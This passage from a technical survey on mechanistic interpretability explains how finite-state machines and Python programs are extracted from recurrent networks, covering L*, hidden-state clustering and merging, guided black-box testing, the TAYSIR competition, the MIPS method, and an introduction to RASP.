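| q and s | q becomes q xor s, s becomes x | q xor s |

All three programs fit every recorded hidden state and every transition. With eight clusters and three bits, there are 840 possible labellings instead of three, though some would need very awkward update rules.

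If the alignment map has to be linear, the positions of the clusters can rule out some programs. Suppose the four clusters lie at the corners of a square, with p changing from left to right and s from bottom to top. A straight line can separate the two values of p or of s, but the values of q lie on opposite diagonals, as in XOR, so no line can separate them and only the first program passes. If the clusters lie at the corners of a tetrahedron instead, a plane can separate any two from the other two, so all three programs pass.

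## Automaton extraction with and without access to hidden states

A researcher can also extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network without looking at its hidden states. Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest machine if they give the same outputs on every continuation, and testing a continuation only requires running the network. Researchers have therefore run both white-box and black-box methods on the same networks.

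### Angluin's L*

Dana Angluin published L* in 1987. It learns a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a particular string is accepted.
- An equivalence query proposes a whole machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the reply must include a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed machine misclassifies.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix, and the entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is accepted. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

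Suppose someone trained a network to accept strings with an odd number of ones, but it actually accepts only strings with exactly one 1. L* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix, and also looks up what happens when it adds one symbol to a prefix:

| Prefix | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | A |
| 0 | no | A |
| 1 | yes | B |
| 10 | yes | B |
| 11 | no | A |

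The network's answer for the string 1 differs from its answer for the empty string, so 1 becomes a second state, and L* also looks up 10 and 11. Both match an existing state, so L* proposes the parity machine, which has two states and in which a 1 switches between A and B and a 0 changes nothing. This machine fits all five answers, but it does not match the network on every string.

A good reply to the equivalence query would be 111, which the parity machine accepts and the network rejects. L* then adds 11 and 111 to its prefixes. The empty string and 11 still have the same row, but adding a 1 to each gives 1, which the network accepts, and 111, which it rejects. They can't be the same state, so L* adds 1 as a second suffix:

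| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | no ones so far |
| 1 | yes | no | exactly one |
| 11 | no | no | more than one |
| 111 | no | no | more than one |

There are now three different rows, and the resulting three-state machine is correct.

Every machine that L* proposes is the smallest one that fits the answers so far. If the network behaves like a finite-state machine and every equivalence query gets a correct reply, L* finds the smallest equivalent machine in polynomial time. The hardness results for fixed examples don't apply here, because L* chooses its own examples.

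Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) notes that answering them is undecidable in general. The methods below that use L* differ mainly in how they look for counterexamples.

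### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a network's hidden states to answer the equivalence queries. Their method divides the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. It explores the network one symbol at a time from the initial hidden state, and follows the same path through the machine that L* has proposed. It doesn't continue a path beyond a region it has already visited. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

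- The network and the machine disagree about the current string. That string is a counterexample.
- Two strings reach the same region but different states of the machine. Some suffix must separate those two states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network contradicts the machine on either one, L* gets a counterexample. If not, the region was too large, and the method splits it with a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary between the hidden states.

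If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the method accepts the machine.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string. But regions that are too large can end the search too early. In the example above, suppose the proposed machine is the parity machine and the hidden states for the empty string and for 11 lie in the same region. The exploration reaches 11, finds no conflict and goes no further, so it never tries 111 and the method accepts the wrong machine.

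As a precaution, the method divides the space along up to ten neurons at once in the first split and checks a few additional strings. The extended version of the paper, by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), reports that without these precautions, the machines extracted from one group of networks trained on ten-state machines had an average of 1.7 states and agreed with the networks on about 55% of strings.

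With the precautions, the method extracted the correct machine for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under a second. Weiss and colleagues then generated 30 random machines and trained 180 networks on them, half gated recurrent units (GRUs) and half long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have an additional memory vector. They also ran k-means on the same networks. The table gives match accuracy on strings of 100 symbols for the hardest group, machines with ten states and three input symbols. Each figure is an average over ten networks.

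| Network | Hidden size | L* with hidden states | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | 500 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GRU | 50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GRU | 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GRU | 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The comparison is a little unfair to k-means, which could use at most 31 clusters. In the clustering tests on known machines, even four clusters per state were often too few.

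It is less clear that L* needed the hidden states. On the Tomita grammars, Weiss and colleagues also tried answering equivalence queries with random strings alone, which worked every time, though it took about ten seconds per grammar. Hidden states clearly helped on balanced parentheses, where the strings can also contain any of 26 letters. Random strings almost never contain deeply nested parentheses that match. In 400 seconds, random search led to machines that handled parentheses nested two deep for a GRU and three deep for an LSTM. The search with hidden states reached a depth of eight on both networks, and its counterexamples were mostly short strings such as "((()))".

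### Errors that the test sets missed

The extraction also found mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. The GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but one counterexample was a string with unbalanced parentheses that it accepted. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method soon found that it misclassified "25.net", which has no @.

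For the email network, however, the method never produced a useful machine. After about three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what this network had learned. The counterexamples were still useful because each is a definite error that anyone can check, even if the extraction doesn't finish.

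### Merging similar hidden states

Hidden states have a larger role in the method of Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. It needs no equivalence queries:

1. Run the network on a few hundred short strings. After every symbol, record the hidden state and whether the network accepts the string so far.
2. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix. The string ab, for example, gives the states "empty", "a" and "ab". The tree reproduces the recorded answers but rejects every string it doesn't contain.
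3. Merge two states if the network gave both the same answer and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above 1 − κ. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction.) Merging creates loops, which let the machine handle strings of any length.
4. Minimise the result.

The choice of κ relies on saturation, the assumption that every neuron's value is close to −1 or 1. If every value were exactly −1 or 1, the network would have finitely many hidden states and would already be a finite-state machine. With 100 neurons, two such states that differ in one neuron have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Merrill and Tsilivis set κ to 0.01, which puts the similarity threshold at 0.99 and keeps the two states separate.

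Real hidden states are only approximately saturated. If ε is the greatest distance between a hidden vector and its saturated version, both scaled to length one, then Merrill and Tsilivis prove that merging never confuses two saturated states as long as

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε)

where d is the number of neurons. For d = 100 and κ = 0.01, ε must be below about 0.029, so each hidden vector has to point within about 1.7 degrees of its saturated version. They didn't choose κ by measuring this, because a small value worked well enough in practice. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. That does no harm under saturation, where all vectors have the same length, but the method could wrongly merge states in a network that stores information in the length.

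If the threshold is too strict, the machine has duplicate states, which minimisation can remove. A threshold that is too loose causes more serious errors. With κ = 0.5, the machine for Tomita 2, the language of repetitions of "ab", accepted only the empty string.

Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on simple recurrent networks that were trained on the Tomita grammars and classified every test string correctly. With 300 strings per grammar, it found the correct machine in all five runs for grammars 1 to 6. For grammar 7, it did so in three of the five runs and agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings on average. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six grammars but scored only 57% on the seventh.

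They also compared networks at different stages of training. A network for Tomita 6 had perfect accuracy on test strings after both two and 20 passes through the training data, but the method needed far fewer strings to extract the correct machine after 20. For grammars 1 to 6, the merged machine also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training went on, which resembles the merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe observed. The hidden states therefore reveal a difference between networks that their test scores don't, though minimising the machine removes it.

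### A stronger black-box search

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues ignored the hidden states and used L* with a testing method borrowed from software engineering. Each test string starts with symbols that lead to one of the states in the machine L* has proposed, and continues with random symbols. This way the tests cover all parts of the machine, including states that purely random strings might rarely reach.

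The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) gives the details. The researchers trained networks with two layers of 50 neurons to perfect accuracy on each Tomita grammar. They then gave three methods 500 seconds each on the same networks: the original code of Weiss and colleagues, a method that tested random strings, and the researchers' own method. The table shows how many states the extracted machines had. Its second column gives the number of states in the smallest machine for the grammar itself.

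| Grammar | Correct machine | L* with hidden states | L* with random strings | L* with guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For grammar 3, the white-box method returned exactly the five-state machine that the network was supposed to learn. But the network does not match that machine exactly, because guided testing found strings on which they disagree. Finding the first such string took 1,428 guided tests, compared with 33,929 random tests. L* then proposed a machine with 26 states, and each of the next six machines took at most 124 guided tests to refute, presumably because a larger machine guides the testing in more detail.

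Muškardin treats a machine's size as a measure of its accuracy, because L* adds states only when the network's answers require them. A larger machine captures more of the network's distinctions, but it does not necessarily agree with the network on more strings, as the 134-state machine for email addresses shows. The table also gives one representative run per network, not an average.

The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the sizes. On balanced parentheses, the white-box method found two counterexamples, "))" and "(())", and then accepted its machine. Guided tests refuted this machine in under five seconds. A version of these tests that favoured symbols leading to a new state refuted it in a few hundredths of a second, but its designers had chosen that version knowing that only parentheses should matter. Weiss and colleagues had reached a depth of eight on their own networks, so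 the white-box method may have stopped early because of the particular network or settings.

Random testing has the advantage of a statistical guarantee. The researchers chose the number of tests so that, with 99% probability, the accepted machine would be wrong on at most 0.1% of strings. But the guarantee applies only to strings drawn the same way as the tests. For balanced parentheses, guided testing refuted the machine that random testing had accepted after 15 tests, and later counterexamples took at most 354 tests each.

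So guided testing without hidden states found errors that the white-box search missed. This result is about two particular search methods. A researcher could run both and keep every counterexample that either finds, because running the network confirms each one.

### The TAYSIR competition

In 2023, the organisers of the TAYSIR competition gave participants trained recurrent networks and transformers without telling them what tasks the networks had learned. Participants had to replace each network with a simple model that behaved the same way. Forty teams registered and seven submitted solutions. The judges tested each model's accuracy on strings the participants hadn't seen, and measured its simplicity by the time and memory it needed to make predictions.

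The black-box method won, as Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) report in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. In the first track, where networks accepted or rejected strings, the results for the 11 networks were:

| Networks | Extracted machine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 8, 9, 5, 5 and 2 states | 0% for network 2, not given for the others |
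| 6 | 18 states | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 7,708 states | 0.075% |
| 9, 10, 11 | approximations, since no finite-state machine fitted | 0.007%, 0.014%, 0.007% |
| 8 | no useful machine | not given |

The second track had ten networks that output probabilities. The team grouped the probabilities into 10 to 200 intervals and treated each interval as a separate output. The resulting machines had 55 to 1,412 states and mean squared errors below one millionth.

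Two results show how much the score could overlook. For network 2, an eight-state machine got every answer right on the judges' strings, but stronger testing produced a ten-state machine. The eight-state machine must therefore differ from the network on at least one string that the judges didn't include. For network 6, stronger testing found many counterexamples to the 18-state machine, even though its error rate was only two in a million.

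The method worked on transformers without changes because it used only their outputs. But a transformer doesn't carry a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so the extracted automaton's transition table need not resemble anything the transformer computes.

### Later comparisons

Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept the white-box approach but split regions more simply, by placing a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states instead of training a support vector machine. In tests on 27 languages with a ten-second limit, the extracted machine agreed completely with the network for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Extraction was also significantly faster than with support vector machines.

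It is hard to tell how much the hidden states contributed, because the method runs the network on all strings in order and could compare the network's outputs with the machine's directly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues didn't compare the method with guided testing. They point out that a machine can match a network's outputs without capturing its exact internal behaviour.

### A search guide or a criterion of correctness

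When L* uses hidden states, it uses them to choose which strings to try. It never rejects a machine because its states fail to correspond to the network's. If a network behaves exactly like some finite-state machine, there is only one smallest machine with that behaviour, and L* returns it whenever the search for counterexamples succeeds, with or without hidden states. The hidden states then provide a gain of zero bits, as defined earlier, and the preference for the smallest machine alone determines which of the machines with that behaviour L* returns.

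For the parity network from the previous section, for example, the white-box and black-box versions of L* would both return the two-state machine and get a perfect score, although the three-state machine describes the hidden states better.

A researcher could therefore also use hidden states to judge correctness, accepting a machine only if its states correspond to the network's. But the smallest machine that reproduces the network's outputs always passes this test if the alignment map from hidden states to machine states can be any function. Two strings that share a hidden state have the same future outputs, so they also lead to the same state of the smallest machine. The test can reject that machine only if the researcher restricts the map, for instance to linear functions.

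One way to do this is to adapt the clustering tests on known machines, which used linear classifiers trained to read a machine's state from the hidden state. One could apply the same test to an extracted machine, using new strings. This might help with the network for Tomita 3, from which guided testing extracted a machine with 3,945 states. If a linear classifier could read the five states of the intended machine from nearly all the network's hidden states, the network would look like a five-state machine that occasionally makes mistakes. If it couldn't, the network might be using another method that usually gives the same answers. The competition's score couldn't distinguish these two cases, because it depended only on outputs and the resources used to make predictions.

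## From a recurrent network to Python code

L* uses hidden states, if at all, to decide which strings to test. MIPS, the method that Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a program out of them. The name stands for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, where mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks compute their answers internally. MIPS runs without human help:

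1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task.
2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler, equivalent form.
3. Translate its hidden states into bits or integers.
4. Write the functions f and g as lookup tables over these values, and find a short formula for each table.
5. Insert the formulas into a Python loop that reads the input one item at a time.

### Choosing a network

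Five numbers describe a network's size: the number of hidden neurons n, and the width and depth of each of the two MLPs, f and g. Michaud and colleagues allowed about 75 million combinations and ranked them from simplest to most complex, giving priority to fewer layers, then fewer hidden neurons, then narrower MLPs. They tried increasingly complex sizes, training five networks at each, until one of the five got all 65,536 sequences in a test batch right. They then searched back down for a smaller size that also worked.

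The number of hidden neurons the search found, n, often matches what the task requires. For example, to output the number from k steps earlier, a network must store the current number and the k before it, and the search found n = k + 1. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed only one hidden neuron, and the most any task needed was 81.

Someone who wants to explain an existing network can't take this step. They could train a smaller network on the same task, but it might use a different algorithm.

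### Simplifying the weights

The weights of even the smallest network usually look random, partly because hidden states have no natural coordinates. Suppose that f is linear apart from a constant, and that g starts with a linear layer:

f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, g(h) = G(Uh + c)

For any invertible matrix A, one can define new hidden states h′ = Ah and adjust the weights to compensate:

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab, U′ = UA⁻¹

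A network can store the same information in different ways without changing its output on any input. For example, a network that adds the last two numbers might store the latest number as h₁ and the one before as h₂. At each step, h₁ becomes x, h₂ becomes the old h₁, and the output is h₁ + h₂. If h₁ stores the sum instead, then h₁ becomes h₁ − h₂ + x, h₂ becomes h₁ − h₂, and the output is h₁. Training on outputs doesn't favor either version.

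MIPS looks for a simple choice of coordinates by applying five normalisers, always in the same order:

- Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. It only makes the next calculation more stable.
- The Jordan normal form makes W as close to diagonal as possible, so that each hidden dimension depends on few others.
- The Toeplitz transformation changes the coordinates again in a way that leaves W alone and simplifies V, the weights on the input.
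- De-biasing removes any part of the constant b that W would erase at the next step, and corrects c to match.
- Quantisation rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

If f isn't linear, MIPS calculates W as though the nonlinear functions were absent. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the network's behaviour, but rounding changes it slightly.

Computing the Jordan normal form also requires deciding what counts as zero. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a W with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is exactly 0, this matrix moves the second number into the first place, as a program does when it passes a remembered value along. If δ is 0.01, the Jordan form instead has two separate numbers, which W multiplies by 0.1 and −0.1 at each step. Training never produces an exact zero, so without a tolerance MIPS would never find the form that passes a value along. MIPS uses a generous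 tolerance, treating any δ smaller than 0.7 as zero.

### Bits: a network that adds

One task is to add two ten-digit binary numbers from right to left. The search found a network with two hidden neurons, a two-layer f and a linear g. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, which form four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. These states are clearly discrete, though hidden states in general may not be.

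We can call the clusters P, Q, R and S and describe the network's behaviour in a small table. The last column gives MIPS's final labels.

| Cluster | Output | Next after digits 0, 0 | Next after 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Next after 1, 1 | Label (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | P | Q | R | 0, 0 |
| Q | 1 | P | Q | R | 1, 0 |
| R | 0 | Q | R | S | 0, 1 |
| S | 1 | Q | R | S | 1, 1 |

The Boolean autoencoder represents each cluster as a string of bits. With 2ⁿ clusters, there are (2ⁿ)! ways to assign the n-bit strings, or 24 for four clusters. MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest Python program. Here, a is the output digit and b is the carry.

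Next, MIPS needs a formula for each new bit. It always considers the disjunctive normal form, which lists every combination of inputs that gives a 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1, and then keeps the shorter one. The new carry is 1 for four combinations of the old carry and the two digits, and the shorter way to express this is that their sum is greater than 1. With more descriptive names and a more compact loop, the resulting program is:

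```
digit, carry = 0, 0
for p, q in zip(first, second):
    digit, carry = p ^ q ^ carry, p + q + carry > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol ^ means XOR. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the digit pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It outputs 0 with a carry of 1, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 1 with no carry. The outputs read from right to left are 100, which is 4 in binary. The program is a ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the addition taught at school.

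### What the clusters leave open

The other labellings give working adders too. As with the four clusters of the parity network, the 24 labellings amount to three different programs. Let e be 1 when the digit and the carry differ, and let t be the number of ones among the old carry and the two new digits:

| Stored bits | Updates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a is 1 if t is odd, b is 1 if t is at least 2 | a |
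| b and e | b is 1 if t is at least 2, e is 1 if t is 1 or 2 | b xor e |
| a and e | a is 1 if t is odd, e is 1 if t is 1 or 2 | a |

All three programs fit the four clusters and every transition between them, so the choice among them depends on simplicity rather than on the hidden states. The program with a and e must compute the old carry as a xor e before it can calculate t. The program with b and e has updates about as short as those of the ripple-carry adder, but it is more complex overall, mainly because its output formula is longer.

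If the only candidates are programs with two bits of memory, the hidden states add zero bits of information. A correct adder needs at least four states, so an adder with two bits of memory must use exactly these four, and the outputs alone determine its transition table up to the 24 ways of labelling the states (leaving aside the starting values). The hidden states are consistent with all 24 labellings because MIPS allows any assignment of labels to clusters.

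A linear alignment map would have been more selective. As in the parity example, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear map cannot recover one of the bits a, b and e. This restriction leaves 8 of the 24 labellings, a gain of about 1.6 bits.

Even with arbitrary labels, the clusters rule out some programs that use more memory. For example, a program that also stored the last pair of digits would need several states where the network has only one cluster, if small differences within a cluster are ignored. The clusters also make a search unnecessary, because MIPS can read the transition table directly from the recordings.

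Trying every labelling becomes impractical as the number of clusters grows, since 8 clusters have 40,320 labellings and 16 have about 21 trillion. MIPS succeeded on the parity of the last two and three bits but failed on the last four, possibly because that task requires 16 states if the output depends only on the state.

The program MIPS returns is also only the shortest of the few forms it tries. One task is to compute the parity of the number of positions so far where both inputs were 1. The update is a xor (b and c), where a is the previous parity and b and c are the inputs, but MIPS wrote it as a list of four combinations.

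Its program for bitwise AND keeps two bits of state, although the task needs no memory. The output should be 1 exactly when the current digits, c and d, are both 1. When only one of them is 1, the program's next state depends on whether the previous digits were both 0, but this never affects the output. The network is linear with a single hidden neuron, and a small remnant of the neuron's previous value could have split one cluster of hidden states into two. If so, this program describes the network better than "c and d" does, and a black-box search for the shortest program would have missed the extra state. But the extra state could also be an artefact, because a linear network that weights both digits equally has three main clusters, and the Boolean autoencoder needs the number of clusters to be a power of two.

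### Integers: finding a lattice

For tasks with larger numbers, MIPS looks for hidden states that lie on a lattice, a regular grid of points that may be stretched and slanted. Its integer autoencoder writes each hidden state as

h = Bk + o

where k is a list of integers, the columns of B are the steps of the lattice, and o is its origin.

Michaud and colleagues explain the method with one neuron whose recorded values include 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. Subtracting an origin of 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 is missing because none of these values is 4.7.

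The gaps determine the step size, but not where to start counting or in which direction. Counting up from 1.7 gives the integers 0, 1, 3 and 4, and counting down from 7.7 gives 4, 3, 1 and 0. Either choice would produce a working program, with different constants. For the running total of a list, MIPS produced a program that starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. Starting at 0 and adding would have been simpler, so MIPS doesn't always produce the simplest program, despite its bias toward simplicity.

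Noise makes it harder to find the step. Suppose one of the gaps is 3.02 instead of 3. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a greatest common divisor, divides 3.02 by 1.5 and gets a remainder of 0.02. Since 0.02 goes into 1.5 exactly 75 times, the algorithm returns a step of 0.02, which fits perfectly but makes the gaps 75 and 151 steps long. MIPS avoids this by treating remainders below a threshold as zero. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining errors.

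With two hidden dimensions, MIPS uses areas instead of lengths. Suppose the differences between hidden states include the vectors (2, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The pairs of vectors span parallelograms with areas 2, 3 and 0. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 1, so the smallest cell of the lattice has area 1. To find such a cell, MIPS applies the steps of Euclid's algorithm to the vectors. Subtracting (2, 0) from (3, 0) gives (1, 0), which together with (0, 1) spans a cell of area 1.

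Many other pairs of vectors describe the same lattice. For example, (3, 5) and (4, 7) also span an area of 3 × 7 − 5 × 4 = 1, and every point with whole-number coordinates is a whole-number combination of them. In general, multiplying a lattice's vectors by an integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 gives the same lattice, because the inverse of such a matrix also contains only integers. MIPS again favors simplicity by choosing short vectors. It subtracts whole-number multiples of one vector from another until this no longer shortens any of them.

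If f is linear, MIPS can use a quicker method. An input x contributes Vx to the hidden state when the network reads it, WVx one step later, W²Vx two steps later, and so on. The vectors V, WV and W²V are therefore candidate lattice steps, and MIPS keeps the longest ones. In a network that adds the last two numbers, only V and WV differ noticeably from zero.

Once it has the integers, MIPS searches for formulas. If a table is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise, it tries every formula of up to six symbols and checks each one on 100 rows of the table. The symbols are variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value.

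### Two programs for one sum

The effect of the choice of lattice steps is easiest to see in a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Michaud and colleagues extracted a program from it with and without the normalisers:

| | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
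| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The program on the right keeps the last five numbers in a queue and adds them up. The one on the left looks like nonsense, but it gives the same output for every input. If x₀ is the latest number, x₁ the one before, and so on, its variables are:

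- a = 198 − x₁ − x₂
- b = x₀ + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 11
- c = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3
- d = 483 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄
- e = x₁ + x₄

The conversion also works in reverse. For example, x₁ = b + d − 472, and then x₄ = e − x₁. Apart from the constants, an integer matrix with determinant 1 converts the queue into the other program's variables.

Recorded hidden states can't distinguish the two programs, even if the alignment map has to be linear, because each program's variables are linear functions of the other's, plus constants. Interventions can't distinguish them either, because the network is also linear and, ignoring small errors in its weights, both programs correctly predict the effect of swapping any of their variables. One could reasonably call them two ways of writing the same algorithm, though only one is readable.

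Without the assumption of a lattice, the variables could be any five independent weighted sums of the last five numbers, including sums with weights like 0.37. The assumption restricts the weights to integers and requires their matrix to have a determinant of 1 or −1. There are still infinitely many such matrices, and the normalisers and the preference for short steps determine which one is used.

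### Position or velocity

The choice of lattice steps can also change what a program seems to be about. Three of the tasks that MIPS solved simulate a moving object. In one, a spring pulls the object back towards zero:

velocity becomes velocity + input − position
position becomes position + velocity

The program that MIPS extracted stores the current and previous positions (one with a minus sign, and both with added constants) rather than the velocity. It calculates the new position as the current one minus the previous one plus the input, which is correct because the velocity is the difference between the two positions. For a similar task with constant gravity instead of a spring, MIPS returned a program that stores the position and the velocity.

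Either network's hidden states can be described as two positions or as a position and a velocity, because an integer matrix with determinant −1 turns the first pair into the second. The difference between the two programs therefore doesn't show that only one network tracks velocity. Even if the entries are limited to −1, 0 and 1, there are 40 2×2 matrices with determinant 1 or −1. Ignoring order and signs, they give five different pairs of variables for the spring.

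### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 62 small tasks, such as adding, counting and finding the maximum of a list. MIPS solved 32, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

The conditions were very different. GPT-4 Turbo had to infer the rule from sample lists in its prompt, first as a formula and then as Python code, and had three attempts. The networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model couldn't, not to show that it was better. They point out that language models could write many programs far beyond what MIPS can do.

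The result is now mainly of historical interest. Language models have become much better at programming since GPT-4 Turbo, and most of these tasks need only a few lines of code, so a current model would probably solve far more of them. No rerun appears to have been published. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests a transformer designed for program extraction, mostly on tasks from this benchmark, but compares it with the published MIPS results rather than with a newer language model.

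A breakdown by the kind of formula that MIPS had to find is more informative than the total:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas with integers | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean formulas | 15 | 10 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen of the successes, more than half, are linear, and 13 of those only require the network to return or add up recent numbers. These are also the tasks for which the hidden states least constrain the choice of variables.

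### Why MIPS failed on the others

One of the two main causes of failure that Michaud and colleagues describe is noise, together with the distortions that nonlinear functions introduce. In a task whose output is the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one, the hidden states almost form a lattice, but the lookup table contains a few wrong integers. A person could guess the formula from the table, but MIPS can't, because its search accepts only formulas that fit every row it checks. Michaud and colleagues suggest extracting the formula from a smaller range of numbers, where the distortions should matter less.

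The other cause is continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the network is a finite-state machine, but a network can also store information in a number that varies smoothly. The researchers think this explains why MIPS fails on the three tasks where the network must output the most frequent number so far, among two, three or four possible values. They expect MIPS could handle such tasks if its programs could contain floating-point variables.

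The limit of six symbols may also have contributed. MIPS failed to extract addition in bases 3 to 7, although the networks for bases 3, 4 and 5 had no measurable error. In base 3, the new digit is the remainder when b + c + d is divided by 3, where b is the carry and c and d are the digits. In the notation that MIPS searches, this formula takes seven symbols: three variables, one constant and three operations. If the correct formula isn't among the candidates, better hidden states can't help. MIPS then returns a placeholder formula, so it always produces a program, but in these cases the program gives wrong answers.

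### What counted as success

Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a network learned to perform with 100% accuracy. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked. The chance of getting a program for an arbitrary task of this kind would be lower.

A task counted as solved if the program gave the right answer every time. This score checks only the program's outputs, and it compares them with the correct answers instead of the network's outputs. These are the same if the network is always right, but each network only had to get one test batch completely right. If a network made a mistake on a rare input outside that batch, a correct program would disagree with it there and the task would still count as solved.

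The score also doesn't measure whether the program's variables correspond to hidden states. MIPS builds in some correspondence because it derives its formulas from the network's transitions. If the formulas fit the whole lookup table, the program's updates match the network's on every recorded transition. Michaud and colleagues did not test the programs with interchange interventions, so their evidence covers only states the network reaches without intervention.

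They also proved the binary adder correct. They translated the Python program by hand into Dafny, a language with an automatic theorem prover, and added statements of what it should do. Dafny proved that the program gives the right ten-digit result for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, ignoring any carry out of the last place. There are 1,048,576 such pairs, so a computer could check them one by one, but a proof can in principle cover programs with far too many inputs to check.

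The proof applies only to the program. To extend it to the network, one would have to show that the network always moves to the cluster that the program predicts. For ten-digit numbers, one could check this by running the network on every pair, but for numbers of any length, one would need to prove that small errors in the hidden state never accumulate enough to push it into the wrong cluster. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also extracts finite-state machines by grouping a recurrent network's hidden states. Its proofs, too, are about the extracted machines, and apply to the networks only if further conditions hold.

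## Networks whose program is known or readable by construction

MIPS has to infer from recorded hidden states which variables a network stores. Researchers who build the network themselves can avoid this step. They can write a program first and compile it into weights, so they know the alignment map from the start. Or they can train a network whose architecture gives every variable its own labelled place.

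Both approaches build on RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute.

### RASP and Tracr

A RASP variable holds one value for each token in the text. For "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Programs combine such variables with three kinds of operation:

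- An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position. Multiplying `indices` by 3, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
- Select compares every position with every other and returns a grid of ones and zeros, which records the positions each one should draw on.
- Aggregate averages a variable over the selected positions. If a position selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, it receives 15.

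This program computes what share of the letters so far are x's:

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position selects itself and everything before it, so `frac` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

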